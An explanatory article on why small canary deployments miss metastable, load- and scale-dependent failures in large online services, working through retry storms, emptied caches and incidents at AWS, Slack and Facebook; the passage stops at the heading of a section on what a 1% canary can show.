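# Metastable and scale-dependent failures that small canary deployments cannot reproduce

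## What does a canary release test, and what does it assume?

In a canary release, the operators of a live service put a new version of its software on a small share of their servers, or switch it on for a small share of their users, and watch it before going further. If they see no trouble, they usually continue with a staged rollout, widening the release in steps and checking between them, until the new version runs on the whole fleet, meaning all the machines or running copies of a program that provide the service. The name refers to the canaries that miners took underground because gas overcame the birds before it overcame people. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's published handbook on running large services, describes the method as an experiment in which the changed part of the service is the canary and the unchanged remainder is the control.

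Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare all release software this way, but it misses some failures. These occur only under the full load of a busy day, in a large fleet, or when many changed machines interact, so a handful of changed machines can run for days without any sign of them. One important kind is the metastable failure, a degraded state that the system's own behaviour sustains after the original cause has ended. Whether a canary can reveal such a failure depends on what it measures, which is easier to see by following a single request through a service.

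### The path of a request

Google explains its own systems with an invented service that finds a given word in the works of Shakespeare. When a user opens the page, the browser first looks up the address of a server. The browser is the client, the program that asks for work, and the server is the program that does it. A load balancer, which spreads requests over the available servers, picks the address and also directs the later steps. The request goes to a frontend server, which passes the word to a backend server, which looks it up in a database. The answer returns along the same path, and the round trip takes a few hundred milliseconds. Each server that needs something from the next one becomes its client.

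Frontend and backend servers are interchangeable, so if one is busy, another can take the request, but many servers depend on the same data in the database. Hochstein (2026), in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, worries more about overloaded databases than about any other component. An overloaded database is hard to recover, and databases are so complex that engineers may struggle to find out what is slowing them down.

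A cache reduces the load on a database by storing recent answers in fast memory. At some of Google's services, the cache answers most requests. After a restart the cache is empty, and requests take more work to serve until it refills. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* distinguishes caches that only speed up answers from caches that the service needs to carry its normal load. Engineers sometimes add a cache for speed and later find that the service has come to depend on it.

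A server can work on only so many requests at once, and the others wait in a queue. If a response doesn't arrive within a set time (the timeout), the client treats the request as failed, and many clients then send it again (a retry). Under normal conditions, retries keep users from noticing a lost message, and queues absorb short bursts of traffic.

### Load, capacity, latency and goodput

Load is the number of requests arriving per second, and capacity is the most that a system can complete per second. In the Shakespeare example, one backend server handled up to about 100 requests per second in load tests. Google expects a peak load of 3,470 requests per second, so the service needs 35 servers. It is given 37 because updates take one server at a time out of service, and another may fail during an update.

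Latency, the time between a request and its answer, rises before a server runs out of capacity. In load tests at Amazon, Yanacek reports in *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, latency is higher on a busy server than on a quiet one, and past a certain point it deteriorates quickly. Queues cause much of this delay. In an example from Google, each request takes 100 milliseconds to process and the queue has room for ten requests per worker. A request that takes the last place in the queue waits one second and gets its answer after 1.1 seconds. The server has then reached saturation, meaning it is at capacity.

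How a service behaves near that point is hard to predict from its design. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a service that wrote a diagnostic record whenever a backend returned an error. Writing the record took more processor time than handling a normal response. Under overload, backend responses began to time out, and more timed out while the service was busy recording the earlier timeouts, until everything stopped. With few errors to record, the same code would have used almost no processor time.

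A slow answer is useful only if it arrives before the timeout. Yanacek points out that if the median latency equals the timeout, half of all requests fail, even though the server may complete them all. Engineers therefore distinguish the requests a server receives from its goodput, the rate at which it completes work whose results arrive in time and are used. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, compares an overloaded server to a restaurant kitchen that keeps cooking for guests who have left. Retries add to the waste because the server may then have two requests to process when the client needs only one answer.

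### A staged rollout, step by step

Operators avoid sending a new version to every server at once because doing so can defeat redundancy, the practice of running more copies than the work requires. In *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, the AWS engineer Brooker (2022) calculates how much redundancy improves availability. A service on one server that is down for a month each year works about 92% of the time. With two such servers, either of which can carry the load, the figure rises to 99.3%, and with three it rises to 99.95%, provided that they fail independently. A faulty release that reaches all of them at once makes them fail together, and if they always failed together, the service would work only 92% of the time.

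AWS (2021) describes its own release procedure in an account that the engineer Clare Liguori first published in June 2020. At the time, AWS had 24 regions worldwide containing 76 zones, and each zone was a separate part of its region's data centres. A change must first pass tests in environments that imitate the live service, and some teams include a short load test. It then moves into the live service as follows.

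| Step | Where the new version runs | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | A single machine or its equivalent, typically with at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone | 1 hour |
| First wave | One region with few requests, one zone at a time | 12 hours |
| Second wave | One region with many requests, one zone at a time | 2 to 4 hours |
| Third wave | Three regions in parallel | 2 to 4 hours |
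| Fourth wave | Up to 12 regions in parallel | 2 to 4 hours |
| Fifth wave | All remaining regions | 2 to 4 hours |

Every wave again starts with one machine. Most teams then replace at most a third of a region's machines at a time, so that the others can carry the load, and some replace as few as 5%. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

Much of that time is waiting, which engineers call bake time. Some faults do not appear in the first few minutes, especially when few people are using the service. AWS therefore counts requests as well as hours, and a pipeline may have to wait until customers have called a particular function at least 100 times. The waits are longest at the beginning, when operators know least about the change. Microsoft waits to expose a change to the full range of load, including office workers in the morning and gamers in the evening,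 according to del Amo Casado in *Advancing safe deployment practices*. Microsoft also starts on a larger scale, with entire "canary regions" that host internal services and a small set of invited customers.

Engineers don't normally watch AWS releases. The deployment system monitors error rates, latency, and processor, memory and disk use, and if any of them crosses its threshold, the system restores the previous version. This rollback has often begun before the engineer on call opens the alert. The single machine running the new version has its own alarms, because its errors may be too few to notice in the service's total. In Google's worked example, a canary receiving 5% of the traffic fails 20% of its requests, but the service as a whole has an error rate of only 1%.

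Other operators divide the steps differently. Google typically goes from a few machines in one data centre to all the machines there, and then to all machines everywhere. When it switches on a feature by user instead of by machine, an intermediate group is usually 1 to 10 percent of users. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a sequence that begins with the company's employees and then moves to growing shares of its customers, starting with those on free plans.

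A staged rollout protects only against faults in the changes that go through it. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, released its software in stages but not changes to its configuration, the settings that control how the software behaves. A new setting could reach 90% of its servers within seconds, and two such changes caused global outages in November and December 2025. By May 2026, Cloudflare had moved most of its internal configuration changes to the same staged process.

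### What canaries catch

Canaries are good at finding faults that appear on any single machine. A program that crashes at startup will crash on the first machine that runs it. A program that returns errors for a common type of request, or takes twice as long to handle each request, will also do so on that machine. Google advises operators to look for the most obvious problems, such as crashes and failed requests, in the first and smallest stage, and to leave subtler measures to a later, larger stage.

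The comparison works because the canary's share of the load matches its share of the servers. If it is one machine in a hundred, it gets about one request in a hundred, the same as each of the other machines. With a similar mix of requests on similar hardware, a difference in error rate or latency most likely comes from the change. The main advantage over a test environment is that real traffic also contains requests that no tester thought of.

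Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. This is the company's own estimate, and it does not explain what caused the other three quarters. Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 is a clearer example of a failure that a canary would probably catch, because it began with a data file that the software could not read. Cloudflare expects that its new process would catch the same file early, before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible, because the software would have failed on the first few machines just as it did on all of them.

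Brooker adds that releasing in steps reduces the number of customers who suffer from a fault, but not the likelihood of the fault. Even that reduction depends on a person or an alarm detecting the fault in time.

### The assumption that a part stands for the whole

A canary release assumes that the few changed machines behave as all the machines would if all were changed. Google relies on this assumption when it calls the canary's error rate "a stark illustration of what a full deployment would bring". Under this assumption, if 20% of requests fail on the canary, 20% would fail everywhere after a full deployment. The inference is sound as long as a machine's behaviour depends only on its own software and the requests it receives, as with a crash at start-up.

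Brooker points out that the waiting times also assume a fault will appear within hours or days. Brooker thinks this is likely for faults that arise from ordinary customer behaviour, but much less certain for subtle ones, which may take longer to appear than anyone is willing to wait.

A canary can fail to represent the full deployment in three ways, one of which is load. Google notes that performance defects typically appear only when a service is busy, so a canary that runs at a quiet hour is unlikely to trigger them.

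Fleet size also matters. If a new version opens more connections to a shared database, ten machines running it add little to the total, but a whole fleet may use up every connection the database allows.

The last is interaction between the canary and the control. They often share databases, networks and other servers, so a badly behaved canary can slow the control down too. Both groups then get worse together, and comparing them reveals little or nothing. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome. It can even pass through the user's device, when a response from the canary changes the device's next request and the control receives that request. Google's remedy is to check the service against fixed targets as well as against the control. This detects harm that both groups already share, but not harm that will begin only when more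 machines have changed. Brooker expects some changes to cause this delayed harm, because a new component can change the behaviour of a whole system in ways that are hard to predict, and even a performance improvement can introduce metastability.

Rollback similarly assumes that restoring the old software restores the old behaviour. Brooker objects that rollback restores the program but not the state of the system. Corrupted or lost data stay that way. Queued requests and half-finished work are also part of that state, so a service running last week's version again may still have to work through the backlog that this week's version created.

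## How can a brief fault leave a system overloaded for hours?

In October 2025, such a backlog kept part of Amazon's cloud from working for three hours after engineers had repaired the original fault. In one region, DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, had lost its entry in the internet's address system, so programs could not find it. The entry was missing from 11:48 p.m. until 2:25 a.m., according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). During that time, a program that manages the region's physical servers could not carry out its regular checks on them. Each check renews a server's lease, a registration that expires after a while, so without the checks the leases slowly ran out. AWS does not start new virtual machines on a server that has no lease.

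When the database returned, the program began to renew all the servers' leases. The region has so many servers that renewals timed out before they finished, and each timeout put another attempt in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The database was working again, but customers still could not start new virtual machines. The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began to restart the machines running the program, which emptied its queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

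*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this pattern a metastable failure. A temporary event, called the trigger, starts the failure, and a feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, keeps it going. Facebook's *Solving the mystery of link imbalance* (Bronson, 2014) compares such a failure to gridlock, in which cars blocking an intersection stop the traffic, and the stopped traffic keeps those cars from leaving.

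Bronson and colleagues distinguish three states. In the stable state, the load is low enough that the system recovers by itself from any temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, the load is higher and the system still serves every request, but a large enough trigger would cause a lasting failure. In the failed state, the system is permanently overloaded and its goodput is close to zero. A stable system can become vulnerable just by gaining users. Its error rate need not change, so operators may not notice.

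### A retry storm in numbers

Retries are the most common sustaining effect. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues found them in more than half of the failures they surveyed for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022). Their slides for the paper contain a simple example.

A service can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. The trigger is another program on the same machines, which starts to use some of their resources and reduces the service's capacity to 600. The service now falls behind by 100 requests each second, and a queue forms.

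The outcome depends on how long clients wait for a response. Suppose they wait one second and then retry once. After six seconds, the queue contains 600 requests, a full second of work, so every new request will time out. When the clients retry, the service receives 1,400 requests per second, 700 new and 700 retries.

Now the other program stops, and the capacity returns to 1,000. The service used to handle its 700 requests per second easily at this capacity, but it is now receiving 1,400, so the queue grows by another 400 every second. The servers take the oldest requests first, but the clients that sent them have already stopped waiting. Those clients retry, which keeps the load at 1,400. The system is now what Brooker, in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, describes as "Up, but down." Its servers run at full capacity and complete 1,000 requests per second, but their goodput is zero.

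A shorter or weaker trigger would have done no lasting harm. If the other program had stopped after three seconds, only 300 requests would have been waiting, and the service would have cleared them in about a second, before any client timed out. If capacity had fallen only to 750, no queue would have formed. In a laboratory test by Huang and colleagues, a database recovered from a nine-second slowdown but not from a ten-second one.

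### How much load is safe?

The example leads to a general condition. Let L be the number of new requests per second, C the capacity, and r the number of times a client may retry each request. If every attempt fails, each request produces 1 + r attempts, and the total load is L(1 + r). There are three cases:

- If L(1 + r) is below C, the system is safe. Even when every client uses all its retries, the servers work faster than the attempts arrive. The queue shrinks, answers begin to arrive in time, and the retries stop.
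- If L is below C but L(1 + r) is above it, the system is vulnerable. It works normally until a trigger sets off the retries, and then the retries alone can keep it overloaded.
- If L is above C, the system is overloaded even without a trigger.

The boundary between safe and vulnerable is therefore a load of C/(1 + r). With a capacity of 1,000 requests per second, the boundary is 500 if clients retry once, 333 if they retry twice, and 200 if they retry four times. If clients retry without limit, no load is safe.

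Google warns that when several layers of a service each retry failed requests, their attempts multiply. If each of three layers makes up to three attempts, one user request can become 27 database requests. A database that can handle 1,000 requests per second would then be safe only up to 37 user requests per second.

Huang and colleagues prove a more general version of the condition, which also covers loops that reduce capacity. The safe load is the normal capacity divided by both the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load and the largest factor by which it can reduce the capacity. Garbage collection, in which a program frees memory holding data it no longer needs, can reduce capacity. Under overload, waiting requests fill the memory, so the program spends more time on garbage collection and less on requests, and the queue grows further. If this halved the capacity in the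 example, and clients also retried once, the safe load would be 250 requests per second instead of 500.

A load above the boundary makes a metastable failure possible but not certain, because the trigger must first overload the system. A system that can handle 1,000 requests per second must lose 450 of that capacity before a queue forms at a load of 550, but only 50 at a load of 950. Huang and colleagues therefore describe degrees of vulnerability, which depend on the load, how fast the loop builds up, and how large and long the trigger is.

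The same arithmetic explains why the failure continues after load returns to normal. The table shows a service with a capacity of 1,000 whose clients retry once.

| New requests per second | Total load if every request fails | If the service is healthy | If the service has already failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 800 | It stays healthy | It recovers |
| 700 | 1,400 | It stays healthy | It stays overloaded |
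| 1,100 | 2,200 | It becomes overloaded | It stays overloaded |

At 700 requests per second, the service can be healthy or overloaded, depending on what happened earlier. Although 700 was harmless before the trigger, operators must reduce the load below 500 to end the failure. Reducing it to 600 would not help, because the total would still be 1,200. Charapko (2024) uses similar figures in *It is OK to be Metastable*, where a system that normally carries 750 requests per second recovers only when the load falls below 500.

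Recovery is slow if the load is only just below the boundary. If the queue grows by 400 requests per second during a two-minute failure, 48,000 requests are waiting at the end. If operators then let in 450 new requests per second, the total load is 900 per second, the queue shrinks by 100 per second, and it takes eight minutes to clear. A restart discards the queue at once. Brooker considers metastability an important reason why turning a system off and on again so often fixes it.

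### An emptied cache

A cache can sustain an overload even if no client retries. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests per second. Adding a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service handle 3,000 per second, because only a tenth of them reach the database. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times its capacity.

Normally the cache would soon refill, because the application stores each answer it fetches from the database. But an overloaded database responds slowly, and if the response comes after the timeout, the application has nothing to store, so the next request for the same item also goes to the database. Even if all the cache servers are running again, they stay nearly empty, which keeps the database overloaded.

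Suppose a service receives L requests per second, its cache answers a share h of them, and its database can handle D requests per second. The database then receives L(1 − h) requests per second. The service works as long as this is below D, but it is safe from the loop only if L itself is below D. In the example, every load between 300 and 3,000 requests per second is vulnerable. Losing only part of the cache can start the loop. At 2,000 requests per second, the database normally receives 200, and it becomes overloaded once the cache answers less than 85% of requests.

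A staged rollout triggered a failure of this kind at the messaging service Slack on 22 February 2022. Nolan (2022), in *Slack’s Incident on 2-22-22*, reports that engineers were upgrading a program that tracks which servers are available, a quarter of the fleet at a time. Two of these steps had gone well the week before, but the third coincided with the busiest time of the day. Whenever the program restarted on a cache server, that server briefly disappeared from the list of available servers and an automatic system replaced it with an empty one, so the cache could answer fewer and fewer requests.

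The query that listed the members of a group conversation made this worse. Slack had split its database into many parts, and the query had to search all of them if even one entry was missing from the cache. The load on the database therefore rose faster than the number of missing entries. Most of these queries timed out, and the cache could not refill.

The engineers paused the upgrade early in the incident, before they suspected it, but by then pausing it made no difference. Limiting how many users could start a new session helped, although it locked some of them out. When the engineers raised the limit too far, the database became overloaded again, so they had to lower the limit and raise it in smaller steps. They also changed the query so that it fetched only the missing entries.

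### Errors that cost more than successes

An overload can also persist because failed requests take more work than successful ones, as in the Google service that wrote a diagnostic record for every error. Suppose a failed request in the retry example takes 1.5 times as much work as a successful one. If all 700 requests per second were failing, they would take as much work as 1,050 successful requests, which is more than the capacity of 1,000. They would then continue to fail even if no client retried.

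Google makes the same point with a server that refuses requests above 10,000 per second. If it receives 10,100, it refuses 100, the clients retry those a second later, and the load rises to 10,200, then 10,300 and so on. Whether the server recovers when new requests fall to 9,000 per second depends partly on how much work it takes to refuse a request. If it takes almost none, the server has time for the requests it accepts, but if it takes a lot, the retries may keep the server overloaded.

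Facebook was down for about two and a half hours on 23 September 2010, its worst outage in more than four years, because of how its software handled errors. Facebook's programs kept copies of their configuration settings in a cache, and when a program found an invalid setting there, it fetched a new copy from a group of databases. This worked well if only the cached copy was wrong, but that day an engineer's change made the original in the databases invalid too (Facebook, 2010). Every program that read the setting tried to repair it, and the databases received hundreds of thousands of queries per second.

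The engineers corrected the setting, but the queries continued. The programs treated an error from an overloaded database as another invalid setting and deleted the cached copy. The next program to need the setting found no copy and queried the databases again, so each failed query led to more queries. To break the loop, Facebook had to stop all traffic to the databases by turning off the site, then let users back slowly.

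Engineers who do not recognise such a loop can strengthen it. After an overload at the music service Spotify in 2013, its engineers added detailed logging of failed requests to find the cause. Huang and colleagues recount that in the next overload, the logging added work to every retry.

### Connections that gather on one link

In 2014, Bronson described a recurring overload at Facebook that had gone unexplained for more than two years and involved no retried requests or faulty components. Facebook's data centres connect pairs of network switches with several cables, which together act as one link. A switch uses a fixed formula to assign each connection to a cable, which should spread the traffic evenly when there are many connections. Sometimes, most of the busy connections ended up on one cable, which became overloaded and lost data while the others were nearly idle. The overload lasted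 until engineers diverted the traffic or changed the formula.

The affected cables always carried traffic between databases and a group of cache servers. Each cache server kept a set of open connections to the databases. To keep few connections open, it sent each query over the connection it had used most recently and closed any connection that had been idle for ten seconds.

When a user logged in after a long absence, the cache server sent 50 or 100 queries to one database at once. Answers that travelled over a congested cable arrived last, so those connections were the most recently used, and the server reused them first for its next queries. It closed the connections on fast cables when they fell idle. It opened new ones on random cables as needed, but the same selection applied to them. Over time, most of the remaining connections were on the congested cable. One cache server could not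 have overloaded a cable, but hundreds did this simultaneously.

Facebook's engineers fixed the problem by changing the rule so that a server chose the connection it had used least recently, and by closing every connection after a maximum age. They then tested their explanation by restoring the old rule and congesting a cable on purpose. Whenever they switched to the new rule, the imbalance disappeared within seconds. They could not produce it at all under the new rule, which showed that the same trigger was harmless without the loop.

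The case also supports Bronson and colleagues' argument that the root cause of a metastable failure is the sustaining effect, not the trigger. Large file transfers, broken hardware and bursts of database queries had each triggered the imbalance at some point. Preventing one of these would have left the others, but the new rule dealt with all of them. Similarly, Nolan points out that a brief network fault could have emptied Slack's cache as the upgrade did.

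Every metastable failure still needs a trigger, so calling the loop the root cause is partly a judgement about what is most useful to repair. That judgement is less clear when the loop comes from something the system needs. Facebook could give up its old rule and accept a few extra connections, but few services could do without retries or caches. Huang and colleagues accept that engineers may not be able to remove a sustaining effect completely, and also advise them to detect triggers quickly and end them before the loop builds up.

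### Overload, cascades and metastability

A metastable failure can look exactly like ordinary overload until the trigger ends. Haeberlen (2025) notes in *Modeling Metastability* that a system in ordinary overload then returns to its normal rate of work. In the earlier example, a service's capacity falls from 1,000 to 600 requests per second while it receives 700. If its clients wait as long as necessary and never retry, 6,000 requests are waiting after a minute. Once capacity returns to 1,000, the service clears them in 20 seconds without an operator's help. Huang and colleagues define metastable failure as permanent overload, though other researchers argued in 2026 that overload is only one form of metastability.

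In a cascading failure, the remaining parts of a system take over the work of those that have failed and become overloaded in turn. If the failed servers can restart and resume their share of the work, the cascade ends soon after its cause and is not metastable. Google describes a cascade that persists. A service is healthy at 10,000 requests per second, but at 11,000 some of its servers crash. The others receive their requests and crash too. Reducing the load to 9,000 does not help, because each server that restarts receives far more than its normal share and crashes again. If only a tenth of the servers are working at any moment, the load has to fall to about 1,000 before the service can recover.

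The link imbalance at Facebook was metastable but not a cascade. Work moved from the idle cables to the overloaded one, rather than from failed parts to healthy ones as it does in a cascade.

Engineers often use "cascading failure" and "metastable failure" for the same events. Nolan calls Slack's outage a cascading failure and cites Bronson and colleagues to explain why it lasted. Both terms fit because the trouble spread from the cache to the database and then sustained itself.

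### Why operators accept the risk

Operators could avoid these failures by keeping every system in the stable state, but this is expensive. To serve 700 requests per second safely when clients retry once, a service needs capacity for more than 1,400, although 1,000 is enough on a normal day. In the cache example, the operators would need a database ten times as large, and the cache would no longer save them any database capacity. According to Charapko, avoiding the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible and otherwise tends to mean paying for many machines that do little.

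Changes that improve everyday measurements can also make a system more vulnerable. Adding retries reduces the number of errors that users see on a normal day, so a team that reviews its error rate weekly will conclude that the service has improved. Brooker warns that the same change can turn a small outage into a retry storm. Bronson and colleagues observe more generally that improvements to the common case encourage operators to run a system further above its safe load. For example, operators can use the capacity that a cache frees to serve more users.

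A more efficient component can make a failure worse. Slack's newer system for replacing missing cache servers was faster than its predecessor, so it put empty servers into use more quickly during the upgrade. Nolan considers it the better system, but finds that its efficiency made the outage more severe.

Operators who accept some vulnerability must still decide how much to accept. Huang and colleagues write that engineers cannot work out in advance what will happen in a large system if the load increases, another service slows down, or messages become larger and take more processor time. Engineers therefore choose a level of load by "a best guess", which is sometimes wrong.

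## How common are these failures, and how long have they been known?

Nobody knows how common these failures are, because companies publish reports on only some of their failures. The best available count is from 2022, when Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. They also studied one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 failures at 11 organisations.

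### What the survey counted

Huang and colleagues drew mainly on the pages where cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft explain outages to customers, but also used reports from smaller companies and weekly digests of outages. In each report, they looked for a temporary trigger, a loop that kept the trouble going afterwards, and a recovery that required engineers to reduce the load, giving the most weight to the loop. Many reports lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement, and they marked several cases as only plausible.

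One of the 21 failures does not fit the paper's definition of a metastable failure. A group of servers running the database Cassandra was using only 10 to 30% of its capacity and recovered by itself within about ten minutes once the trigger was gone. The other outages with a stated duration lasted from just over an hour to more than three days, with a median of 6 hours and 40 minutes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each had four of the 21 failures. At AWS, metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages in a decade.

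About 45% of the failures began with an engineer's error, such as a faulty release, or with an unnoticed bug. About 35% began with a load spike. These groups overlap because 45% of the failures had more than one trigger. Retries sustained 11 of the 21 failures. In others, the feedback loop came from resource-intensive error handling, programs competing for the same data, or servers repeatedly electing a new leader. The most common remedy, used in more than 55% of cases, was load shedding, which means refusing some requests so that the rest can be completed. Engineers also restarted servers, added capacity, or changed rules such as the number of retries allowed.

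A deployment or configuration change set off five of the 21 failures. Three more followed other planned work: a rolling restart, maintenance, and a capacity increase. Engineers reversed, halted or corrected the change in all five cases, but they also took other steps, such as shedding load or restarting servers. This fits the idea that rollback does not end a metastable failure, although the reports do not prove that the extra steps were necessary.

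Huang and colleagues do not report how many of the five changes had gone through a canary release. In the 2013 Google case, engineers had skipped the testing phase. Just before a holiday weekend in 2021, Microsoft engineers released code that used too much processor time. Low traffic that weekend may have hidden the problem from the checks.

Engineers sometimes respond to one failure in a way that makes another more likely. In June 2014, storage servers in SimpleDB, an AWS database, overloaded the service that confirmed they were still part of the system. After several retries, the servers stopped serving data. AWS engineers decided that the servers should keep retrying in future, which could make the same kind of overload worse. About a year later, DynamoDB had a similar failure in which storage servers did keep retrying, though it is unclear whether the earlier decision contributed.

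### What public reports leave out

Metastable failures make up a smaller share of all failures than the 3.5% found in public reports (21 of 600). Companies mostly write public reports about severe incidents, and metastable failures tend to be severe because they last for hours. A fault that an automatic rollback ends in two minutes rarely gets a report.

Other biases lower the count instead, because companies do not announce mild failures and a short report may leave out the loop that would identify a failure as metastable. The share attributed to retries may be too high, because retries are easier to recognise in a brief account than an unusual loop such as Facebook's link imbalance. The figure for load shedding was bound to be high, because the researchers used load shedding as one of the signs of a metastable failure.

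Later work supports the view that these failures are rare overall but common among the worst outages. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) call them rare and add that the usual safeguards at a large cloud provider prevent or limit the vast majority of failures. Several of these researchers work at AWS and can see incidents that never become public. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastability as a rare source of failure but "a surprisingly common culprit in widely reported outages". The AWS figure of 4 in 15 is consistent with this, but with only 15 outages, reclassifying one would change the share by about seven percentage points.

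Nobody appears to have updated the count since 2022. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) is larger, with 950 public incident reports, but nearly half come from the software company Atlassian and none from AWS. Its categories include cascading failures and exhausted resources, but not metastable failures. Even counting outages of every kind is difficult. The Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* combines public reports with surveys and anonymised data from its members, and still calls outage tracking "neither simple nor consistent".

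### A failure inside Twitter

Public reports miss cases like the one at Twitter, which set off internal alerts but never became an outage. It happened in a core service that had run for several years, with frequent releases and regular stress tests. On a busy day, engineers raised the load to test how the service would handle a peak.

The load peaked after 48 minutes, and the share of successful requests began to fall. Operators started shedding load at 83 minutes and shed more at 106 minutes. The load was then more than 20% lower than at 40 minutes, before the trouble began, yet the queue was more than 50% longer and the success rate was still falling. The service recovered only after a restart.

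Huang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop between the queue and garbage collection. In data from three ordinary days, they found that longer queues coincided with longer garbage collection, even at the same load, and that longer garbage collection coincided with higher latency. These are only correlations, so they also reproduced the loop in a laboratory.

Similar incidents happened many times at Twitter, and engineers responded to whichever symptom they noticed. They sped up other services when those were slow, changed the memory settings when garbage collection took too long, and added servers when processors were busy. Each change made the service less vulnerable but didn't remove the feedback loop.

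### How large a trigger does it take?

For the laboratory version, Huang and colleagues wrote a small program whose jobs each used about one megabyte of memory. They paused new jobs so that requests piled up, then let the program continue. They varied the length of the pause and the load, which ranged from about 60 to 200 requests per second. At low loads the program mostly recovered unless the pause was very long, but at high loads even a short pause caused a lasting failure. With 384 megabytes of memory instead of 256, it could recover after longer pauses and at higher loads.

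A second experiment ran MongoDB, a widely used database, on three servers holding copies of the same data. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The trigger was a temporary cut in the main server's processor time.

| Successful requests per second before the trigger | Cut in processor time | Length of the cut | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | Recovers |
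| 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | Recovers |
| 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Stays overloaded |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Recovers |

In the run that failed, clients made about 20,000 attempts per second and goodput fell by about 90%, to 600 per second. The researchers continued each run for 500 seconds to rule out a late recovery. They show only one run of each combination, so the exact boundary between recovery and failure may partly reflect chance. The recovery at 4,200 requests per second also does not prove that this load is safe, since a longer or deeper cut might have caused a lasting failure.

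The third experiment reproduced the emptied cache. A web application used a database of 34.6 million entries and a one-gigabyte cache, and the researchers deleted the most popular items from the cache. They counted a failure as metastable if the application had not recovered after an hour. At low loads, it recovered even from the loss of the whole cache. The higher the load, the smaller the loss needed to cause a metastable failure.

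Two settings affected how much of the cache the application could lose and still recover. Raising the timeout from one second to two made the application less vulnerable but slower to notice failed requests. A cache that answered about 95% of requests recovered more easily than one that answered 80%, because most requests were for a few popular items, which were quick to restore. But the higher rate also let the application serve much higher loads, and it was vulnerable over a wider range of them.

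All three experiments support the prediction that the trigger needed to cause a failure gets smaller as load rises. They are weaker evidence of how often such triggers occur in practice, because the researchers chose settings that would produce failures. Isaacs and colleagues report, based only on anecdote, that producing the failures took "some heroic work".

### Radio networks and the early Internet

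Engineers had studied systems with two stable states decades earlier. In the ALOHA radio network, which the University of Hawaii started in 1971, many terminals sent messages to a central receiver over one channel. When messages overlapped, the receiver lost them, and the terminals resent them after a random wait.

By the mid-1970s, engineers had shown mathematically that such a network could settle into a good state, in which few terminals were resending and messages arrived quickly, or a bad one, in which most terminals were resending, their messages kept colliding, and delays were long. A chance run of collisions could move the network from the good state to the bad one without any outside trigger. Quiet periods, such as nights, would give it an opportunity to recover.

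*Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (Nagle, 1984) described a retry storm in networks that use the Internet's protocols. When load rises suddenly, computers resend messages that are only late, until the network carries every message several times and does a small fraction of its normal useful work. Nagle named this "congestion collapse" and wrote, "This condition is stable." Nagle's team at Ford Aerospace had pushed its own network into this state and watched it persist. Adding memory to the switching computers would not help, because longer queues would delay the collapse but lead to even more copies.

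The Internet had the first of a series of such collapses in October 1986. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. One cause was the rule for how long computers waited before retransmitting data. The rule worked at loads of up to about 30% of capacity, but above that, computers retransmitted data that was only late. Jacobson and Mike Karels changed the software on the sending computers so that they started slowly, waited longer after each failed attempt, and halved the amount of data in transit when some of it was lost.

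### What was new in 2021?

Brooker objects that Bronson and colleagues overstated the novelty of their 2021 paper. Problems like metastable failures were already familiar in control engineering, health care and operations research. AWS had also worked on them for a decade, usually under other names, and Brooker called the phenomenon bistability in a 2019 talk. Brooker still considers the paper important and does not fault a short workshop paper for giving little historical background.

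The objection is correct that the phenomenon is not new. Nagle described the trigger, the loop and the lasting overload in 1984 and tested them in an experiment. But Bronson and colleagues offer a common framework for failures that look different, and Nagle's account does not cover emptied caches or unbalanced links. Huang and colleagues also say the phenomenon is old, but argue that engineers missed the connection between cases because they used so many names for them, including "persistent congestion" and "death spirals". A shared definition made it possible to count such cases across companies.

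Huang and colleagues added the survey, the idea of degrees of vulnerability, and a distinction between effects on load and effects on capacity. Either a rise in load or a loss of capacity can trigger a failure, and either can sustain it, which gives four combinations. Haeberlen was still writing of "a new failure mode" in 2025. Isaacs and colleagues describe how understanding of these failures has progressed from folklore to definitions and models, but find that engineers still cannot reliably predict them.

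Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, say they are the first to explain the underlying cause of metastable failures. In their account, each component responds to a disturbance by acting to restore its own normal state, which disturbs another component. At a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, several servers crashed and the others became overloaded. The overloaded servers failed to send their regular signals, so a control program put them to sleep and woke replacements. Waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep, so the servers still running became overloaded too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

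Overload is part of this loop, but the visible symptom was the changing number of servers. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also list older incidents that earlier studies had overlooked, including one in which a load balancer kept sending work to an overheated machine because the machine appeared idle. If their broader definition is right, a search for lasting overload will miss some metastable failures, and the count of 22 is too low even for the reports that Huang and colleagues read.

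## Why does a small canary miss them?

Simple arithmetic shows why a canary release can miss these failures. Let f be the share of machines that run the new version, and suppose they receive the same share of requests. The examples below use f = 1%.

### What 1% of the machines can show

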